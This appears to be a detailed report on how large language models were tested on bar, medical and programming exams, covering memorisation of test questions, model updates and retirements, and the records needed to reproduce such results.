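Outsiders can check for memorisation by comparing a model's scores on questions from before and after its training data ended. The researcher Horace He noticed that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 on Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests, but none of ten recent ones. Narayanan and Kapoor then tried easy problems from different dates in 2021. GPT-4, whose training data ended in September of that year, regularly solved those from before 5 September but none from after 12 September.

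Problems in the same category are unlikely to have become so much harder within a week, so memorisation is by far the best explanation. GPT-4 could also produce a link to the right contest when given only a problem's title, although it had no internet access. OpenAI used recent problems for the contest results in its own report, so those results were not inflated in this way. GPT-4 ranked below the 5th percentile on those problems.

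*Have LLMs Advanced Enough?* (2023) made a similar comparison for an Indian engineering entrance exam and found a much smaller difference. GPT-4 scored 0.338 on questions from 2023 and 0.396 on older ones. Some of the older exams were easier, which may explain part of the gap. The drop on Codeforces is therefore a poor guide to how much GPT-4 relied on memory in other exams.

Narayanan and Kapoor knew of no clean way to sort the questions in OpenAI's other exams by date. They made an exception for the bar exam, which they thought was probably new because OpenAI had brought in outside collaborators to run it, but only the written half was recent.

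If a model fails when small details of a question are changed, that can be a sign of memorisation. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell changed some details of an MBA exam question in a way that would not confuse a person, and ChatGPT got it wrong. However, a reader who tried Mitchell's version several times on GPT-4 reported a correct answer every time.

### Questions that researchers sent to OpenAI

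Secret questions may leak when someone uses them to test a model. Under the policy quoted in a review by Balloccu and colleagues, OpenAI could train on text typed into the ChatGPT website but did not train on text sent through the API. Users could opt out, but the review found no sign that any researchers had.

Balloccu and colleagues looked for studies of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from the first ten months after ChatGPT's release. In 90 of the 212 relevant papers, researchers had used the ChatGPT website, giving OpenAI about 4.7 million examples from 263 test datasets, sometimes with the correct answers. Most of the 90 papers date from before March 2023, when ChatGPT became available through the API, but some researchers kept using the website until September, often because it was free.

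The 4.7 million is an estimate of what OpenAI could have used, and does not show that OpenAI trained on any of it. The reviewers assumed that researchers had entered a whole dataset unless their paper mentioned taking a sample, which may overstate the total. When several papers used the same dataset, the reviewers counted only the largest amount, which may understate it.

The early ChatGPT exam studies took place before the API was available, so researchers entered the Minnesota finals, the Wharton questions and the medical questions through the website. This could not have affected ChatGPT's answers at the time, but it makes the questions less suitable for testing later models, which may have seen them in training. A few exams pasted without answers probably have little effect. Still, a professor who wants to be sure that a new model has not seen the questions would need to write new ones.

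### How bar questions are built

Even if GPT-4 had never seen the bar questions, the exam might not measure the same ability in a model as it does in a person. In *Rethinking Generative AI's Performance on the Bar Exam*, Barros, Moore and Barros-King argue that GPT-4 did well largely because bar questions are "highly prompted", meaning that they contain many hints about which law applies.

The hints differ by part of the exam. In a multiple-choice question, each option usually combines an answer with a reason, so the options name the rules that might matter. The train-whistle question, for example, mentions first-hand knowledge, habit, routine practice and impressions formed on the spot. The essay questions often list the specific legal issues to discuss. The drafting tasks come with precise instructions and all the legal sources needed.

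Barros and colleagues tested GPT-4 without such help in August 2024, on a first-year property exam from Stetson University's law school. The essay question told a story and asked only for a discussion of the legal issues. They describe three paragraphs of the question in detail.

In one question, Beth sells her land to Carl, and the deed reserves a right of way across it for a neighbour, Abe. In most US states, a seller can reserve such a right for herself but not for a third person, so Abe's right is probably invalid. GPT-4 listed general points about rights of way but missed this rule. When the researchers asked whether Abe's right was valid, GPT-4 answered that it appeared to be. It explained the rule correctly only after they named it, and then invented an exception and reached the wrong conclusion.

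GPT-4 also missed the main issue in the second paragraph, where a fire seriously damages a house after the owner has signed a contract to sell it. The buyer and seller dispute whether the buyer must still complete the purchase. In the third paragraph, about a ban on satellite dishes, GPT-4 missed one of the two main issues. Both answers improved when the prompt named the relevant rules. The answer about the fire became quite good, but the one about the dishes still contained a serious error.

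On 98 multiple-choice questions from the same course, GPT-4 got 54 right, or 55%, which Barros and colleagues call an extremely low score for that class. Katz and colleagues found that GPT-4 answered 79.7% of the bar exam's property questions correctly. The gap is too large to be luck alone. It fits the theory that bar questions contain more hints, but the Stetson questions may also have been harder, and GPT-4 is less likely to have seen them in training.

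The essay experiment is better evidence because the facts stayed the same and only the instructions changed. But it covers just three paragraphs of one exam, and the researchers knew they were judging GPT-4's answers. They did not run the equivalent test on the multiple-choice questions by removing the answer options. Kung and colleagues had tried this with medical questions, and ChatGPT scored no lower on Steps 1 and 3 without the options. That was an older model on a different exam, but the result is a reason to doubt that answer options always help a model much.

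Human candidates see the same hints. The hints could therefore explain why GPT-4 beat the average student on the multiple-choice half only if they help a model more than they help people. This is plausible for GPT-4, which could state many rules but often failed to identify when they applied. Researchers could easily test this by giving students and a model the same questions with and without the hints.

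The weakness was also specific to that generation of models. In August 2025, GPT-5 found the main issues in all three paragraphs without help and got 92 of the 98 multiple-choice questions right. If the researchers had entered the questions through the ChatGPT website a year earlier, GPT-5 could have seen them in training, but o3's high grades on Maryland's finals make it unlikely that memory explains most of the improvement. Still, when Barros and colleagues gave GPT-5 the satellite-dish story a second time, it wrongly claimed that the woman suing her neighbours no longer owned a house there, and concluded that she could not sue.

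### From an exam score to professional competence

The best argument for using human exams is that so many people have taken them. Bommarito and Katz could compare text-davinci-003 with student averages in each subject, and a bar exam has a pass mark that people understand. Barros and colleagues report no student scores, so readers cannot judge for themselves how poor 55% was. Psychologists make similar comparisons. According to MIT Technology Review's *Large language models aren't people*, GPT-3 beat a group of undergraduates on some tests of reasoning by analogy.

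Such a comparison is sound as long as the claim is about exam performance. When Katz and colleagues published their GPT-4 result, Katz's university went further, announcing that the result proved AI could perform complex legal tasks as well as people or better. That does not follow from the score alone. The assessment company No More Marking argues in *What is the right way of assessing AI?* that a test score has no meaning by itself, and that what matters is what one can infer from it.

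Passing the bar exam is reasonable, though imperfect, evidence of a person's competence. Someone who knows enough law to pass has usually spent three years at law school and can also do many things that the exam does not test, such as noticing that a client has left out an important fact. A model can have the knowledge without those other skills. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the bar exam gives too much weight to subject knowledge, which is what language models are good at.

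Mik makes the same point about contracts and evidence, where GPT-4 had improved most. The multiple-choice exam tested GPT-4's knowledge of these subjects, but not its ability to draft a contract or question a witness. Alexander notes that the Uniform Bar Examination also does not test the law of any particular state, so a high score may not carry over to a client's case. The written half is closer to legal work, especially the drafting tasks, but its marks are less reliable.

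*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports that language models did surprisingly well on the 80 multiple-choice questions in Brazil's bar exam but much worse in the second stage, where candidates draft a legal petition and answer open questions. Newer models may have narrowed that gap, as GPT-5 did on the Stetson exam.

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather see studies of professionals doing their normal work with the help of AI. These would be closer to what a law firm or hospital needs to know, but they are much harder to run than an exam. A review that Kapoor co-wrote, cited in Reiter's *benchmarks distract us from what matters* (2025), found that the abilities that would matter most in legal work are the hardest to measure. By contrast, a program can mark 200 multiple-choice answers in minutes, which helps explain why exam scores received so much attention.

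## Models that are updated or withdrawn

Martínez could retest GPT-4 on the multiple-choice half of the bar exam because OpenAI still sold access to the model. By December 2026, OpenAI had shut down every version he could have used, along with text-davinci-003. Researchers can still buy the exam questions, but they can no longer test those models on them.

A company can also change what users get under a model's name while the model is still available. A second test may then give a different score even with the same questions, prompt and grading.

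### How a named model changes

People who use the ChatGPT website have the least control over which model they use, because OpenAI can replace it at any time. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues point out in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) that OpenAI has not always announced such changes or made them for everyone at once. Two people who open ChatGPT on the same day may therefore be testing different versions.

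Researchers using the API request a model by name, but OpenAI can change which version a general name refers to. In 2023, gpt-3.5-turbo referred to the newest version of that model. A program that used this name would have kept running for years with the same code, while the model that answered it changed several times. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud service, planned a similar switch. From 13 November 2024, it would move customers who had chosen automatic updates from the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 to a later one.

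The company can also change the software around a model without changing the model itself. Most chat products put hidden instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's question, and many filter the answer before the user sees it. Some also adapt their answers to a user's past conversations. Outsiders who notice a different answer cannot tell which part of the product caused it. Michaelov and colleagues call this the credit assignment problem. For example, if a company added an instruction to be cautious about legal advice, ChatGPT might refuse to say who should win a lawsuit and lose marks on a law-school essay, even though the model itself had not changed.

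When OpenAI retires a model, it first announces the retirement, which it calls deprecation, and later shuts the model down, after which requests to it fail. It often retires a model from the website and the API at different times. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o, GPT-5 and three other models from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, developers could still use them through the API, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model*.

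### What a dated snapshot fixes

A researcher can avoid names that may be redirected to a different model by requesting a snapshot, such as gpt-4-0613, the version of GPT-4 dated 13 June 2023. A snapshot is supposed to fix the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so that later tests use the same model as earlier ones.

It does not keep the chips and software that run the model the same, and changes in them can alter some answers even at temperature 0. Companies rarely disclose these details. It may not keep the filters the same either, and customers have to trust that the company is running the model they asked for. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) acknowledges that he requested each model by name from a commercial host and could not verify which weights had produced the answers.

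Snapshots can also be retired. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) points out that people who chose the first GPT-4o snapshot in 2024 to make their work reproducible would lose access to it along with the other models.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The best-known study of such changes compares two snapshots each of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, from March and June 2023. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave all four the same eight tasks at a temperature of 0.1. These are the results in the latest version of their paper:

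| Task | What counted | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime? | Correct | 84.0% | 51.1% | +26.6 |
| Counting "happy" numbers | Correct | 83.6% | 35.2% | +17.6 |
| US medical licensing questions | Correct | 86.6% | 82.4% | −0.8 |
| Questions needing several Wikipedia searches | Exact match | 1.2% | 37.8% | almost −9 |
| Visual puzzles | Exact match | about 25% | 27.4% | about +2 |
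| Short programming problems | Code ran and passed tests as delivered | 52% | 10% | −20 |
| Opinion survey | Gave an opinion | 97.6% | 22.1% | about +2 |
| Sensitive questions | Answered directly | 21% | 5% | +6 |

A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually leads to 1. For example, 13 gives 1 + 9 = 10, and 10 gives 1 + 0 = 1.

The medical questions are the task most like the early exam studies, and GPT-4's score on them changed much less than on most other tasks. Between March and June, its score fell by only 4.2 points, but it gave a different answer to 12.2% of the questions. At most 8.2% of its answers changed from right to wrong, and at most 4% from wrong to right. GPT-3.5 changed 27.9% of its answers, while its score fell by less than a point.

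The fall in GPT-4's medical score could still be partly luck. If Chen and colleagues used all 350 official questions from the study they cite by Kung's team, the 4.2-point fall is about 15 questions, or a little over two standard errors. That would be fairly good evidence of a small decline on questions of this kind, but not of a larger or broader one.

Running the same GPT-3.5 snapshot twice on the opinion survey changed 2.8% of the answers for the March snapshot and 7% for the June one. Between the March and June snapshots, 27% of the answers differed, so most of that change must have come from the update rather than random variation.

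### Lost ability or a changed habit

The prime-number result attracted the most attention because it seemed to show that GPT-4 had become much worse at mathematics. Narayanan and Kapoor, the critics of OpenAI's contamination checks, replied that GPT-4's behavior had changed without any loss of ability. The first version of the paper had tested only prime numbers. On such a test, a model that always answers "prime" scores 100% and one that always answers "not prime" scores zero, although neither has checked whether any number is prime.

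The latest version uses 500 primes and 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, which makes the habit visible. In June, GPT-4 called 499 of the composites and 488 of the primes composite, or 98.7% of all the numbers, although the paper gives the total as 99.7%. Its accuracy was 51.1%, barely above the 50% it would have got by always answering "composite".

In March, however, GPT-4 usually followed the prompt's instruction to think step by step, for example by finding the square root of a number and then trying the smaller primes one after another. When the researchers left out that instruction, the March score dropped from 84.0% to 59.6%. In June, GPT-4 ignored the instruction and gave its verdict without the working. Its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4.

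Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation is very plausible because most of the March score depended on steps that the June version no longer wrote. Confirming it would require testing the June version with a prompt that made it write out the steps again. Chen and colleagues do not report such a test for prime numbers.

GPT-4's score on a set of programming problems fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The June version put formatting marks around its code, including a line of three quote marks, although the prompt asked for code only. The website that tested the code could not run it with these marks. Once the researchers removed them, the June version scored 70%, so GPT-4 had improved at solving the problems.

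*Evaluating Diverse Large Language Models for Automatic and General Bug Reproduction* (Kang, Yoon and colleagues, 2023) also reports a drop in performance between versions of a model, which a new prompt reversed. The researchers had built a system in which a model reads a bug report and writes a short test that triggers the bug. With ten attempts per bug, the March snapshot of GPT-3.5 reproduced 164 bugs and the June snapshot only 72. The June version was writing whole files instead of single tests, and the researchers' software could not process them. After they moved the examples to a different part of the prompt and stressed that they wanted a single test, the June version reproduced 168 bugs.

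Exam studies could easily go wrong in the same way, because a marking program like the one in the first bar-exam study can read only answers in the expected format. If an update had made a model explain itself before giving its choice mid-paragraph, its score could have dropped sharply even if it got just as many questions right. A researcher who reports one score from one prompt can't tell a change in format from a change in accuracy until somebody reads the answers.

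### Daily measurements of ChatGPT

Two snapshots three months apart cannot show whether a model changed gradually or all at once. In *ChatLog*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2023) sent gpt-3.5-turbo the same 1,000 questions three times a day, starting on 5 March 2023. The questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Each day, the researchers measured the share of words in the model's answers that also appeared in answers written by people.

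| Period in 2023 | Average share of matching words |
|---|---|
| 5 to 23 March | 0.282 |
| 24 March to 9 May | 0.297 |
| 10 May to 27 June | 0.296 |
| 28 June to 14 August | 0.246 |
| 15 August to 2 October | 0.246 |

The score jumped twice, on 24 March and 28 June, and hardly moved in between. The June change is far too large to be random variation, and a model update clearly explains it. OpenAI had announced a new version of GPT-3.5 on 13 June, and according to Tu and colleagues, the company redirected the general model name to a new version about two weeks after announcing it.

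The March jump is harder to explain. OpenAI's list of retired API models, *Deprecations*, includes no GPT-3.5 chat snapshot dated between 1 March and 13 June. OpenAI may have changed the model or its surrounding software without issuing a new dated version, or the way the researchers collected the answers may have changed. The first period also covers less than three weeks.

Word overlap is a poor measure of whether an answer is right, so Tu's team also ran 20 standard language tests every month. They write in their abstract that most of ChatGPT's capabilities improved over time, but in their table it scored lower in September than in March on 16 of the 20 tests. The largest drop was on a reading test, from 58% to 44%, and its score on school mathematics problems fell from 78% to 74%. The programming and bug-reproduction results are a reason to treat these drops with caution, because an automatic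 score can fall when only the form of the answer has changed.

The long stable periods make old results easier to compare. Exam scores from gpt-3.5-turbo in May and June 2023 probably came from the same model, but scores from July probably came from a different one. However, many papers do not give their test dates, so readers cannot tell whether two scores came from the same model.

### What became of the exam models

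Nobody can still query any of the models from the early exam studies through OpenAI's standard API. Several of the newer models used for comparison are also about to disappear:

| Model | Where it was tested | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT of 15 December 2022 | Minnesota finals, Gilson's medical questions | Replaced on the website, never an API snapshot |
| text-davinci-003 | Both bar-exam studies, accounting questions | Shut down on 4 January 2024 |
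| ChatGPT test versions | Second bar-exam study | Never public |
| Preliminary GPT-4 | Second bar-exam study | Never public |
| Released GPT-4 | Martínez's rerun | Last snapshots shut down on 23 October 2026 |
| o3 | Maryland finals, 2025 | Shutdown due on 11 December 2026 |
| GPT-5 | Medical questions, Stetson property exam | Shutdown due on 11 December 2026 |

Programs could not request the 15 December 2022 version of ChatGPT by name. The oldest ChatGPT snapshot in the API was gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, from March 2023, which was a later version than the one the Minnesota professors had graded. OpenAI shut that snapshot down on 13 September 2024. Kung and Terwiesch did not report which versions they used, so their models would be difficult to identify even if OpenAI had kept every version.

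Text-davinci-003 was available for 13 months. OpenAI announced its retirement in July 2023 and shut it down on 4 January 2024, along with text-davinci-001, ada and curie, the older models that Bommarito and Katz had used for their forecast. When the journal version of the GPT-4 bar study came out in April 2024, readers could no longer test text-davinci-003. OpenAI recommended gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct as a replacement, but a different model's score would not have confirmed or refuted the original one. Digital Matters reports that the replacement was also withdrawn, on 28 September 2026.

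The preliminary GPT-4 and the ChatGPT test versions do not appear on OpenAI's list of retired models. The closest public substitute for the preliminary GPT-4 was gpt-4-0314, named after GPT-4's launch date. OpenAI first said it would retire this snapshot in June 2024 at the earliest, then shut it down on 26 March 2026. It shut down most of the remaining GPT-4 versions, including gpt-4-0613, on 23 October. Batista (2026) confirmed the shutdown four days later in *Fim de uma era*.

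Another host may retire the same model earlier or later than OpenAI does. In 2024, Microsoft's *What's new in Azure OpenAI Service* listed 6 June 2025 as the retirement date for the March 2023 GPT-4, more than nine months before OpenAI's own shutdown. But Microsoft planned to keep the March 2023 GPT-3.5 until January 2025, four months longer than OpenAI did.

### Three days' notice for Codex

On 20 March 2023, six days after GPT-4's launch, OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would shut down Codex, its family of models for writing computer code. Many academics had used Codex in published work or unfinished studies. After they protested, OpenAI agreed to keep Codex available to researchers through a special access programme.

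OpenAI's list still gives two shutdown dates for code-davinci-002, the main Codex model: 23 March 2023 and 4 January 2024, the day text-davinci-003 was also shut down. The protest seems to have given researchers about nine more months with the model, which was enough time to finish a study but not for others to check it years later.

Kang and colleagues had used Codex in an earlier paper on bug reproduction, and they later listed that paper among those that had become difficult to reproduce. They therefore tested 11 open models, whose weights anyone can download and keep. The best one reproduced 125 bugs, compared with 173 for Codex. At the time, researchers who wanted a model that nobody could withdraw had to use a clearly weaker one.

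### Why companies retire models

OpenAI has given different reasons for retiring models. In 2023, when it announced the end of text-davinci-003, it said it wanted to concentrate on its chat API and had no plans to release new models for the older interface that text-davinci-003 used. In 2025, it described the models it was retiring as having "declining usage", and in 2026 it said it wanted to improve reliability and make it easier for developers to choose a model. It also presents retirement as a normal result of launching safer and more capable models. It does not mention cost in these notices, but running an old model for a few remaining users takes up chips that a newer one could use.

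These reasons are sensible for a business. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before withdrawing generally available models, three months for specialised variants and sometimes only two weeks for previews. Companies need that time to move their software to a new model, but it doesn't help a researcher who wants to check a four-year-old exam result.

OpenAI does not always seem to keep to these periods. On 14 October 2026, it gave three months' notice that it would shut down its remaining dated versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, on 14 January 2027. In a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a user complains that this is "without required notice". The complaint is justified unless OpenAI counts these versions as specialised variants. In another thread, a user asks whether anyone has saved answers from gpt-3.5-turbo-0613, the June 2023 snapshot that Chen's team tested.

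Commitments to preserve old models are rare. OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown by asking its sales team, but it does not publish a price or promise to agree. Anthropic went further in November 2025 by promising to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Anthropic could then bring a model back, but the promise does not give outside researchers access in the meantime.

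The most vocal calls for an archive come from people who miss talking to GPT-4o. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) describes a proposal, published on 7 October, in which one of them asks OpenAI to adopt an archive policy for retired models and release GPT-4o's weights under a suitable licence, without the training data or methods. The motive is personal, but the same policy would let researchers rerun old exams. OpenAI has reason to refuse, since competitors could study the weights and nobody could recall them if people misused the model.

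### Ten of fifteen models gone

Open models can disappear from a commercial service even faster than OpenAI's models. Between 30 May and 11 June 2026, Sarkar tested how consistently open models hosted by a company describe the structure of a prompt. When he returned on 17 August, the company had withdrawn ten of the fifteen models he had named, three on 16 June and seven on 15 July. Four of the eight models in his main results were gone.

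Sarkar concludes that nobody can run the study as specified any more. This is true of the service he used, but unlike text-davinci-003, the models are open, so anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can still run them. This allows a rough check, though the results might differ a little on another set-up and the largest models need expensive machines.

The withdrawals also prevented Sarkar from confirming the cause of a mistake. He had reported that models from two Chinese developers were inaccessible. He later noticed that his program stopped waiting for an answer after 60 seconds, and many models that reason at length would take longer. This limit was probably the cause, but he could no longer test the models, so he withdrew the claim and left the question open.

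The bar-exam studies leave similar questions unresolved. Testing text-davinci-003 on a new set of questions would have shown within minutes how much it really gained from ranking three options, but nobody has been able to run that test since OpenAI withdrew the model in January 2024. Sarkar cites Johnson and Obradovich, who reported in 2024 that the withdrawal also prevented them from resubmitting the prompts from their own published study.

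### What a closed model can still show

Michaelov and colleagues ask which scientific conclusions survive when the model is closed, meaning that its maker does not release the weights. Their answer depends on the type of claim:

| Type of claim | Example from the exam studies | Is a closed model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Something is possible | A language model can get 75% on the MBE | Yes |
| How well a named model performs | GPT-4 gets about 75% on the MBE | Only if users can return to the same version |
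| One model is better than another | GPT-4 beats ChatGPT on the MBE | Only if the rest of each system is also known |
| Why a model performs as it does | GPT-4 does better because of its training | Only in principle from its answers, and not at all from its internal workings |

Retiring a model does not affect the first kind of claim. If the scores were correct, a model that could answer three-quarters of the questions existed in March 2023. The second kind of claim is about a product that people can use, and it may stop being true at the next update. Michaelov and colleagues argue that such findings reliably apply only to the particular runs that produced them.

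The second kind of claim requires a company to let users choose an exact version, keep it available for long enough and give credible assurances that it has not changed. The researchers know of no company that does all of this. OpenAI's snapshots meet the first condition, and gpt-4-0314 stayed available for three years, long enough that several groups could have checked results. But OpenAI had not promised those three years in advance, and outsiders could not verify that the snapshot stayed the same.

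Their rule is cautious, and some results stay similar across versions, as Martínez's rerun of the bar exam suggests. But GPT-4's medical score fell by about four points between two snapshots three months apart. The only way to find out which results would hold was to run the exams again, which is no longer possible for GPT-4 through OpenAI's standard API.

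## What must be recorded for an exam result to be repeated

Once a company withdraws a model, researchers can't give it the exam again, but they can still check the result by recalculating the score from saved data, regrading the saved answers, or testing the claim on a new exam or a newer model. Each check needs different records and can reveal different errors.

| Check | What it needs | Errors it can reveal | Possible after the model is withdrawn? |
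|---|---|---|---|
| Recalculation | The mark for every question in every run, and the formulas | Wrong arithmetic, selective averages | Yes |
| Regrading | The full answers, the questions and the grading guide | Marks that are too kind or too harsh | Yes |
| Rerun | The questions, exact prompts, settings and the same model version | Lucky runs, steps missing from the paper | No |
| New test | A precise claim and a procedure that works on other questions | Results that hold for only one exam or model | Only for claims that go beyond the withdrawn model |

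Recalculation is the cheapest check. Katz and colleagues gave GPT-4's two drafting tasks 4.2 and 4.1 out of 6, an average of 4.15. They apparently rounded it to 4.2 before converting it to points. Without that rounding, the tasks earn

4.15 ÷ 6 × 80 ≈ 55.3

points instead of 56, and GPT-4's total drops from 297 to 296. The 4.2 and 4.1 may be rounded too, so 297 could still be right. One point hardly matters here, but readers could not have noticed it if the paper had given only the total.

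How runs are combined can matter far more. Sarkar ranked eight open models by how consistently they described the structure of a prompt, and had measured some prompts more than once. When he used a different but equally reasonable rule for choosing between the duplicate measurements, four of the eight scores changed and the overall result moved by seven percentage points. When he redrew the set of prompts at random many times, the last-place model stayed last in 99% of the draws, but the first-place model stayed first in only 68%. He ran both checks on saved data, after the service hosting the models had withdrawn four of them.

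Regrading would help most with GPT-4's essays, whose marks are the least reliable part of its bar score. Katz and colleagues posted all the essay answers, so trained bar graders could still mark them blind, mixed with ordinary candidates' essays. Mixing them only with the model answers that state bars publish would not be enough, because those are all good answers.

Two studies regraded old law school exams to test whether a language model can grade, which was possible only because the professors had kept the papers and their grades. University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?* describes how Eric Posner and a research assistant used ChatGPT to grade his Contracts exams months after he had graded them himself. Posner found a very high correlation between ChatGPT's grades and his own. This means that the two ranked the papers in a similar order, but the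 correlation would be the same if ChatGPT had marked every paper a full grade lower. In a similar study by six law professors, described in the ABA Journal, GPT-5 received the professors' original grading guides along with the exams.

### What a complete record contains

A complete record of a multiple-choice test takes up little space. Stanford HELM (2024), which publishes results from standard tests of language models, has a public folder for one run of gpt-4-0613 on college biology questions. Its eight files contain the requests, the model's predictions, the statistics for each question and the settings, and total about 0.8 megabytes. OpenAI shut that model down in October 2026, but anyone with these files can still recalculate its score.

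An exam study needs a few more items, especially if people grade the answers:

- **Questions:** the exact edition, any questions left out, and where to get them.
- **Prompts:** the complete text sent to the model, including instructions before and after the question.
- **Model:** the version name and the dates of the test.
- **Settings:** temperature and every other option, including those left at their defaults.
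- **Runs:** all of them, including failed runs and those with prompts that did badly.
- **Answers:** the full replies, not only the letters or marks.
- **Grading guide:** the answer key, or the points a good essay should make and what each is worth.
- **Graders:** who they were, what training they had, and whether they knew which answers came from a model.
- **Human comparison:** who took the exam, when, on which questions, and how their scores were spread.

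The exact prompts are especially important to record. Choi and Schwarcz (2025), in *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis*, found that better prompts raised GPT-4's performance from that of a mediocre law student to above the average. A description such as "we asked the model to rank its answers" is therefore not enough to repeat a study.

Even the first bar-exam study, which published its prompts and its program, leaves some doubt about what the model received. In the program, the prompt for ranking three choices ends with the line "Answer:", which is missing from the published list of prompts and from the example in the paper. Text-davinci-003 continued the text it received, so an extra line at the end could have affected its reply. The effect was probably small, but nobody can measure it now.

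The program could also cause errors when reused. It removes each question's number by deleting everything up to the first full stop followed by a space. If a researcher had already removed the numbers, the program would delete the first sentence of most questions instead. The model would then answer without some of the facts, and its score would probably drop for no obvious reason.

The number of runs does not quite match either. The published program would make 54 runs, three for each of 18 combinations of settings. The published results cover 41, because Bommarito and Katz made only five of the 18 runs planned at temperature 0. They may have stopped early because they expected identical answers at that temperature, which would be sensible, but a reader cannot rule out a technical failure or a decision to drop some runs.

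### Five studies against the list

| Record | Minnesota finals | First bar study | GPT-4 bar study | Accounting | Wharton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Unpublished | On sale | Multiple choice on sale, written part free | 208 published, official sample free to take | In the paper |
| Prompts | Standard wording given | All seven, with one small mismatch | In the repository | In the code | In the paper |
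| Model | ChatGPT of 15 December 2022 | text-davinci-003 | Preliminary GPT-4 | text-davinci-003 | ChatGPT, no version |
| Settings | Website defaults | Given for 41 runs | Given for multiple choice | Given | Website defaults |
| Runs | One per question and prompt | 107, of which 41 summarised | 18 for multiple choice | 180 on own questions | One, plus a retry |
| Answers | Described in the paper | Sample log | Published | Thousands published | In the paper |
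| Grading guide | Professors' usual marking | Answer key, sold with the questions | Answer key, no guide for essays | Answer key | Comments on each answer |
| Graders | Professors, essays blind | Program | Program, and two of the authors | Program | The professor, not blind |
| Human comparison | Same exam, same class | General averages | General averages and pass marks | Pass rates | None |

The Minnesota study has the best human comparison and is one of the hardest to repeat, largely because Choi and colleagues used their own confidential finals. This let them compare ChatGPT with real students, but to regrade ChatGPT's essays fairly, another professor would need the students' papers too, and a law school cannot simply post those online. The accounting study's materials are nearly all public, but no human candidates had taken its questions.

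The GPT-4 bar study has the best records of the three law studies. Its data were detailed enough for Martínez to compare his rerun with the original question by question. Its main weaknesses are the missing essay guide and the use of a preliminary model that only a small group could ever use.

### Questions under copyright

Bommarito and Katz paid about $300 for NCBE's practice material. They were not allowed to republish it, so they instead named the product, its 2019 date and the month they bought it. Others can use these details to get the same questions as long as the seller keeps offering that edition. Martínez bought the questions for the GPT-4 study from a reseller, so the price is not a serious obstacle for a researcher, though it will put off a reader who only wants to check a few answers. A bigger risk is that NCBE may stop selling the material once the current exam ends in 2028.

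Copyright also limits how researchers can publish the model's answers. The program in the first bar study saved each reply in the same file as the full question, so posting those files would have published the exam. The program also produced a table with only the question numbers, the model's letter choices and the correct letters. The researchers could have removed the correct letters and published the rest for all 107 runs, which would have let anyone who bought the exam mark the answers again.

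It would also help if researchers published a digital fingerprint of each question, a short code that a standard program calculates from the text. The code does not reveal the question, but anyone who buys the questions can calculate it from their own copy and check for a match. Even an extra space changes the code, so researchers would also have to publish the program that prepared the text. For the first bar study, buyers could use the fingerprints to tell which of the 210 questions went missing.

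Researchers who own their questions can publish them, but later models may then learn them in training. Davis and Aaronson tested GPT-4 on 105 original science and mathematics problems in *Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter Plug-ins* (2023), and released the problems under a licence that lets anyone reuse them. A follow-up in September 2024 tested OpenAI's o1-preview on the same problems. This made the two models easy to compare, but the problems had been public for 13 months, so o1-preview may have had an advantage that GPT-4 did not.

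A newer model tested on the written half of the GPT-4 bar study may also have trained on the questions and answers. The July 2022 questions are free online, and the study's repository contains GPT-4's answers and links to good answers by real candidates.

However, publishing an exam harms only tests of later models. A professor who writes a new final every year can therefore publish the old one with the model's answers and test the next model on the new one. This is harder for NCBE, which reuses some old questions in new exams.

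### How many papers kept good records

Balloccu and colleagues counted what researchers provided in 212 papers that tested GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 up to early October 2023. Most of these papers were not about professional exams.

| Record | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 192 | 91% |
| Repository with code or data | 113 | 53% |
| Both prompts and repository | 106 | 50% |
| Model version or test dates | 62 | 29% |

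The last row is the most worrying, because the information takes one line to record and is often impossible to recover later. The standard was also low, since a paper that tested ChatGPT on its website only had to say when the tests took place.

Peer-reviewed papers were not consistently better documented than preprints. About 48% of peer-reviewed papers provided both prompts and a repository, compared with 51% of preprints. About 40% gave the model version, compared with 23% of preprints.

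These figures probably overstate how many studies others could repeat, because Balloccu and colleagues excluded empty repositories and dead links but did not rerun the experiments. The first bar study would count as a success in the first three rows, although its published notebook needs data files that are missing from the repository.

### Checklists for authors and reviewers

Balloccu and colleagues recommend that researchers report their prompts and how they arrived at them, the model version, the test dates, and exactly which questions they used if they tested only a sample. They also suggest running every model on the same questions rather than copying other models' scores from earlier papers. Based on his audit, Sarkar adds some items that are easy to forget, such as where each number in a table came from and how the ranking changes under other reasonable methods of analysis.

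Michaelov and colleagues propose a stricter checklist of three questions. Does the paper make claims about a model that go beyond the runs it reports? If so, is the model clearly identified, stable and available to others? And does the paper contain enough information about the model to support such claims?

For the second question, a link and a download date can be enough for an open model. A model available only through a website or an API generally fails, unless the company guarantees that the whole system will stay the same. Authors can still answer "no" with a strong justification, for example that they are studying how people interact with a widely used product. If they give no good reason, Michaelov and colleagues think reviewers may reject the paper.

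Every early exam study would fail the checklist's second question if it were used to show how well a named model does on an exam. The statement "A language model scored 75.7% on this paper in March 2023" would avoid the problem because it describes only one result. The checklist would have encouraged more careful wording without stopping anyone from publishing the scores.

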